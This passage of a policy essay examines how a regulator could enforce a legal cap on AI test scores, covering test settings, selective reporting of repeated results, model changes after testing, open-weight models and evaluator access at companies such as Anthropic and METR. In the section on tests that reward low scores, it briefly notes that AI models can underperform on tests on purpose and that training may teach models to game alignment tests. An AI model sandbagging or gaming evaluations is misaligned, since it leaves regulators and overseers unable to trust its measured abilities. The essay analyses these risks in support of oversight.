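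Regulators could require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, including some not on the previous list, once the model reached a certain loss or number of operations. Only the results of those tests could lead to a ban. The general measure could then be fairly crude, because setting it too low would make the developer pay for some unnecessary tests, which is a much smaller mistake than dissolving a company because of its model's score.

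## Enforcing a score limit

Suppose Congress forbids companies to train, use or release any AI system that scores above 130 on a test whose questions a regulator keeps secret. Suppose also that psychologists have solved the problems with norms and validity, so that a score of 130 means what Congress thinks it means. The regulator would still have to get access to each model, test it properly, watch for later changes and prove a violation in court.

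### Getting a model's best score

An IQ test's manual fixes the instructions and time limits. No such manual exists for AI models, whose scores depend on the prompt, the available tools, the computing time and the number of attempts allowed.

The number of attempts alone can decide whether a model is legal. Take a test of 35 questions worth 3 points each, on which 27 right answers give a score of 127. A model always solves 25 of the questions and has a 20 percent chance on each of the other ten. With one attempt per question it gets 27 right on average, so it scores 127 and is legal. If it gets four attempts and any right answer counts, its chance on each hard question becomes

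1 − 0.8^4 ≈ 0.59

It now gets about 31 right and scores 139. Counting the best of four attempts is realistic for programming or hacking, where a user can try each answer and keep the one that works.

Companies don't agree on such choices now, and they often don't disclose them. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) describes a week in September when Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. In the published results, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored higher than GPT-6 on programming tasks, with Claude Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie doubts that ranking because the companies published very little about the prompts, tools and software used in the tests.

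The same model can score differently depending on who runs it. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares 103 commercial services that run six open-weight models with Artificial Analysis' own copies. In November, 24 of the services scored lower by a statistically significant margin, where chance alone would produce two or three. Some providers save money by storing the model's numbers less precisely or by capping the length of its answers, and some introduce bugs. A regulator who tested a model through one of these services could mistakenly clear it.

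If the law is meant to limit what a system can do, the regulator should look for the system's best score. But more computing time may always raise the score, so there is no obvious point at which to stop testing. Companies can also spend far more on running their models than an outside tester can. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, who puts the difference between AI companies and ordinary users at "like 10,000x". That is a loose guess, but a regulator who gives a model one hour might well clear a system that its developer plans to run for a month.

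Congress could instead set a budget of, for example, $10,000 per test. Other testers could then repeat the result, although the budget wouldn't have covered GPT-6 Astra's $26,000 run on ARC Prize's puzzle games. Computing also tends to get cheaper each year, so a model that was legal when the regulator first tested it could later score above 130 on the same budget, even if the model hadn't changed.

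### Ten tests and one reported score

Suppose the regulator has fixed all the settings, and the only uncertainty left is a standard error of 3 points. That figure comes from tests of people, so the calculations here are illustrative. A model's true score is its average over many repetitions of the test.

A model with a true score of 127 is within a legal limit of 130, but it will score above the limit whenever chance adds more than 3 points. If the standard error is 3 points, that happens in about 16 percent of tests.

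Repeating the test can make matters worse if someone picks which result to report. The lowest of ten independent results is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true score. If a developer tests a model with a true score of 134 ten times and reports only the lowest result, it can expect to report

134 − 1.54 × 3 ≈ 129

A regulator who wanted to ban a model could do the opposite and report the highest.

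| True score | Chance that one test exceeds 130 | Expected lowest of ten | Expected highest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 16% | 122 | 132 |
| 130 | 50% | 125 | 135 |
| 134 | 91% | 129 | 139 |

A regulator who tests a model ten times has an 82 percent chance of getting at least one score above 130 if the model's true score is 127.

Averaging all ten results prevents both abuses. The error falls to 3/√10, or about 0.95 points, and the model at 127 would exceed the limit less than once in 1,000. But this works only if the number of tests is fixed in advance and every result counts. Medical journals have a similar problem with drug trials, and many require researchers to register a trial before it begins. An AI regulator could require companies to register their tests in the same way.

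Repeating a test more often can make its scores more precise. When Artificial Analysis went from 10 to 25 runs per question on a test of recalling facts from long documents, the average 95 percent confidence interval narrowed from ±4.7 to ±2.6 points. The extra runs alone should have narrowed it to about ±3.0. Artificial Analysis also corrected two answers and updated its grading software, which may explain the rest. It warns that raw scores from the old and new versions aren't directly comparable, so a regulator who made the same improvements would have to test every model again.

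Companies can also misreport results without meaning to. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating research and found that the company had counted a missing response in a staff survey as a negative answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it.

Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about a result close to a threshold. Anthropic's public risk report for August put the speed-up its researchers got from AI at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, according to a private version of the report, the overall factor was plausibly above 2. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and would have preferred Anthropic to write "roughly two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section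 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's own estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models was also about 2. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If the legal limit had been 2, a company and a regulator could each have found a defensible analysis that supported their side.

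### A test that rewards a low score

Examiners assume that test takers want high scores, so they mostly guard against cheating that raises scores. A cap rewards low scores, as New London's maximum did for any police applicant who knew about it. AI companies currently have commercial reasons to publish the highest scores they can get. Under a cap, the employees who now search for the best prompt would have a reason to stop at a mediocre one, and they could do so without lying. AI models can also underperform on tests.

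In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outsiders are ready to verify companies' safety claims. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. A score limit would help, because "this model scores below 130" is such a claim. But Cotra also notes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). A legal cap would give companies a new reason to train models in ways that distort their scores.

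A high score therefore deserves more trust than a low one, which may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. The regulator could pay outsiders who get a system to score above 130, much as software companies pay people who find security flaws. With enough outsiders trying, some would exceed the limit by luck, so the regulator would have to confirm each finding with a new series of tests.

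Making it a crime merely to possess a system above the limit would also give developers a good reason not to test their models. They learn a model's score only by testing it once it is finished, and the test could reveal that the company has already broken the law. Congress could avoid this by protecting a company that tests promptly, reports the result and stops using the model.

### Changes after the test

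Suppose a model averages 127 and the regulator clears it. A month later, its developer connects it to better tools and trains it a little more. Together, these changes raise its average to 132, but the regulator's records still show 127.

The law could require a new test after every change, but companies change their models often. In *Both Columns, One Vendor*, Maier (2026) notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 42 days after Opus 4.7, and Opus 5.5 60 days after Opus 5. If the regulator had needed two months for each test, it would have cleared Opus 4.7 after Opus 4.8 was out. Maier also explains that a company can change a model's quality on its own computers through a setting customers can't see. An inspector could check that the model file was unchanged, but that wouldn't reveal a new prompt, a new tool or a longer time limit.

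A safety margin would reduce the number of tests. The regulator might clear only models that score below 124, leaving 6 points for later improvements. But it would have to guess the size of the margin, and further training can raise scores a lot, as Kaplan showed by comparing GPT-4o with o3.

Testing only before release would also miss models that a company uses but doesn't sell. These models matter a great deal if the concern is AI speeding up AI research, because a company can use a new model to develop its successor long before the public hears of either. According to Brinsa, METR therefore dated Anthropic's models from the day most employees could use them. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised an estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. To cover such models, the regulator would have to test them during training or before employees began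 using them.

Downloadable models are harder still to control. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on December 3 the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If a closed model passed 130 in January, a downloadable one might do so by spring or summer. A law that bound only American companies could hold them at 130 while a downloadable foreign model scored higher.

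Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it, and users can keep improving it. The regulator could order commercial hosts to stop offering it. Artificial Analysis tested an average of about 17 hosts per model, a manageable number, but such an order wouldn't affect people who run the model on their own machines. Testing a downloadable model is therefore effective only before its developer publishes it, and the regulator would have to assume that users will later raise its score.

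### What testers can do now

The American government already sees some models before the public does. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

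The government can already take a leading model off the market, and it did so without a legal limit on any score. A company that wanted to avoid the same treatment would have little guidance. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Export controls are also poorly suited to enforcing a cap, because they restrict foreigners' access to a technology, not what an American company's American staff may do with it.

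METR has had the closest look inside a company. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) explains that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access to their models. Over about 11 weeks from August to October, METR saw Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models and its data on training, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

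Anthropic could also redact anything that wasn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the redacted information, saying it was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Both reasons are plausible, and a regulator could respect them by keeping the evidence confidential. But the regulator would need the legal power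 to see all of it, which a parliamentary committee asking by letter evidently didn't have in practice. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test some of their internal models and read the models' reasoning. The companies had no editorial control over the report, but they decided which non-public evidence it could include.

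Dario Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement in September, under which every leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. He cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive such access. Six METR employees work in the company's offices and use its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require some redactions.

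Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with banking because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close socially to the people it evaluates. The point about authority is hard to answer, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Legislation could fix this, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now includes embedded evaluators among five principles for a federal law, along with testing and auditing. A law alone wouldn't supply more evaluators or make them less socially close to company staff.

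Evaluators also need to protect their own confidential information, including the test questions. In August, METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both attacks as near misses.

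The table compares the powers that the imagined law would need with what existed in late 2026.

| Power the regulator needs | Closest thing today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Voluntary framework, up to 30 days ahead | A duty to submit every model |
| Test models used only inside a company | Four companies let METR test some | A right to test without the company's consent |
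| Choose the prompts, tools and computing time | Companies give METR free use of their models | Standard settings and a guaranteed budget |
| See all earlier test results | METR saw Anthropic's internal scores | A right to the complete record |
| Test again after changes | METR staff work inside Anthropic | A duty to report changes |
| Use the evidence in public or in court | METR publishes its conclusions | A power to override redactions |
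| Stop a model | Export controls, as in June | A power that depends on a published limit |
| Stop copies of a downloadable model | Nothing comparable | A way to reach private computers and foreign developers |

Congress could supply most of these with an ordinary statute, as it has for banks, but the last one would require agreements with other countries and would still be incomplete.

### From score to penalty

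Suppose the regulator has these powers and finds that a model averages 134 over ten registered tests. With a standard error of 0.95 points, the result is more than four standard errors above the limit, so the company can't plausibly blame chance. It would instead dispute the settings, perhaps arguing that one attempt per question was fair and that the regulator had allowed four. A court could resolve that fairly easily if the regulator had published its settings before the test, but otherwise the company would have a good argument.

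A court case can easily last longer than a model stays in use, so the regulator would also need the power to suspend a model at once and hold a hearing within days. If the company won, it could resume offering the model.

The heaviest penalties would be better suited to concealment than to a high score. Prosecutors could show from a company's own records that it hid three of its ten tests, or that employees used a model for months before the regulator heard of it. They wouldn't have to persuade a jury that a score of 134 makes a system dangerous. A developer who exceeded the limit by accident would also be more willing to report it if the penalty were a suspension rather than prison.
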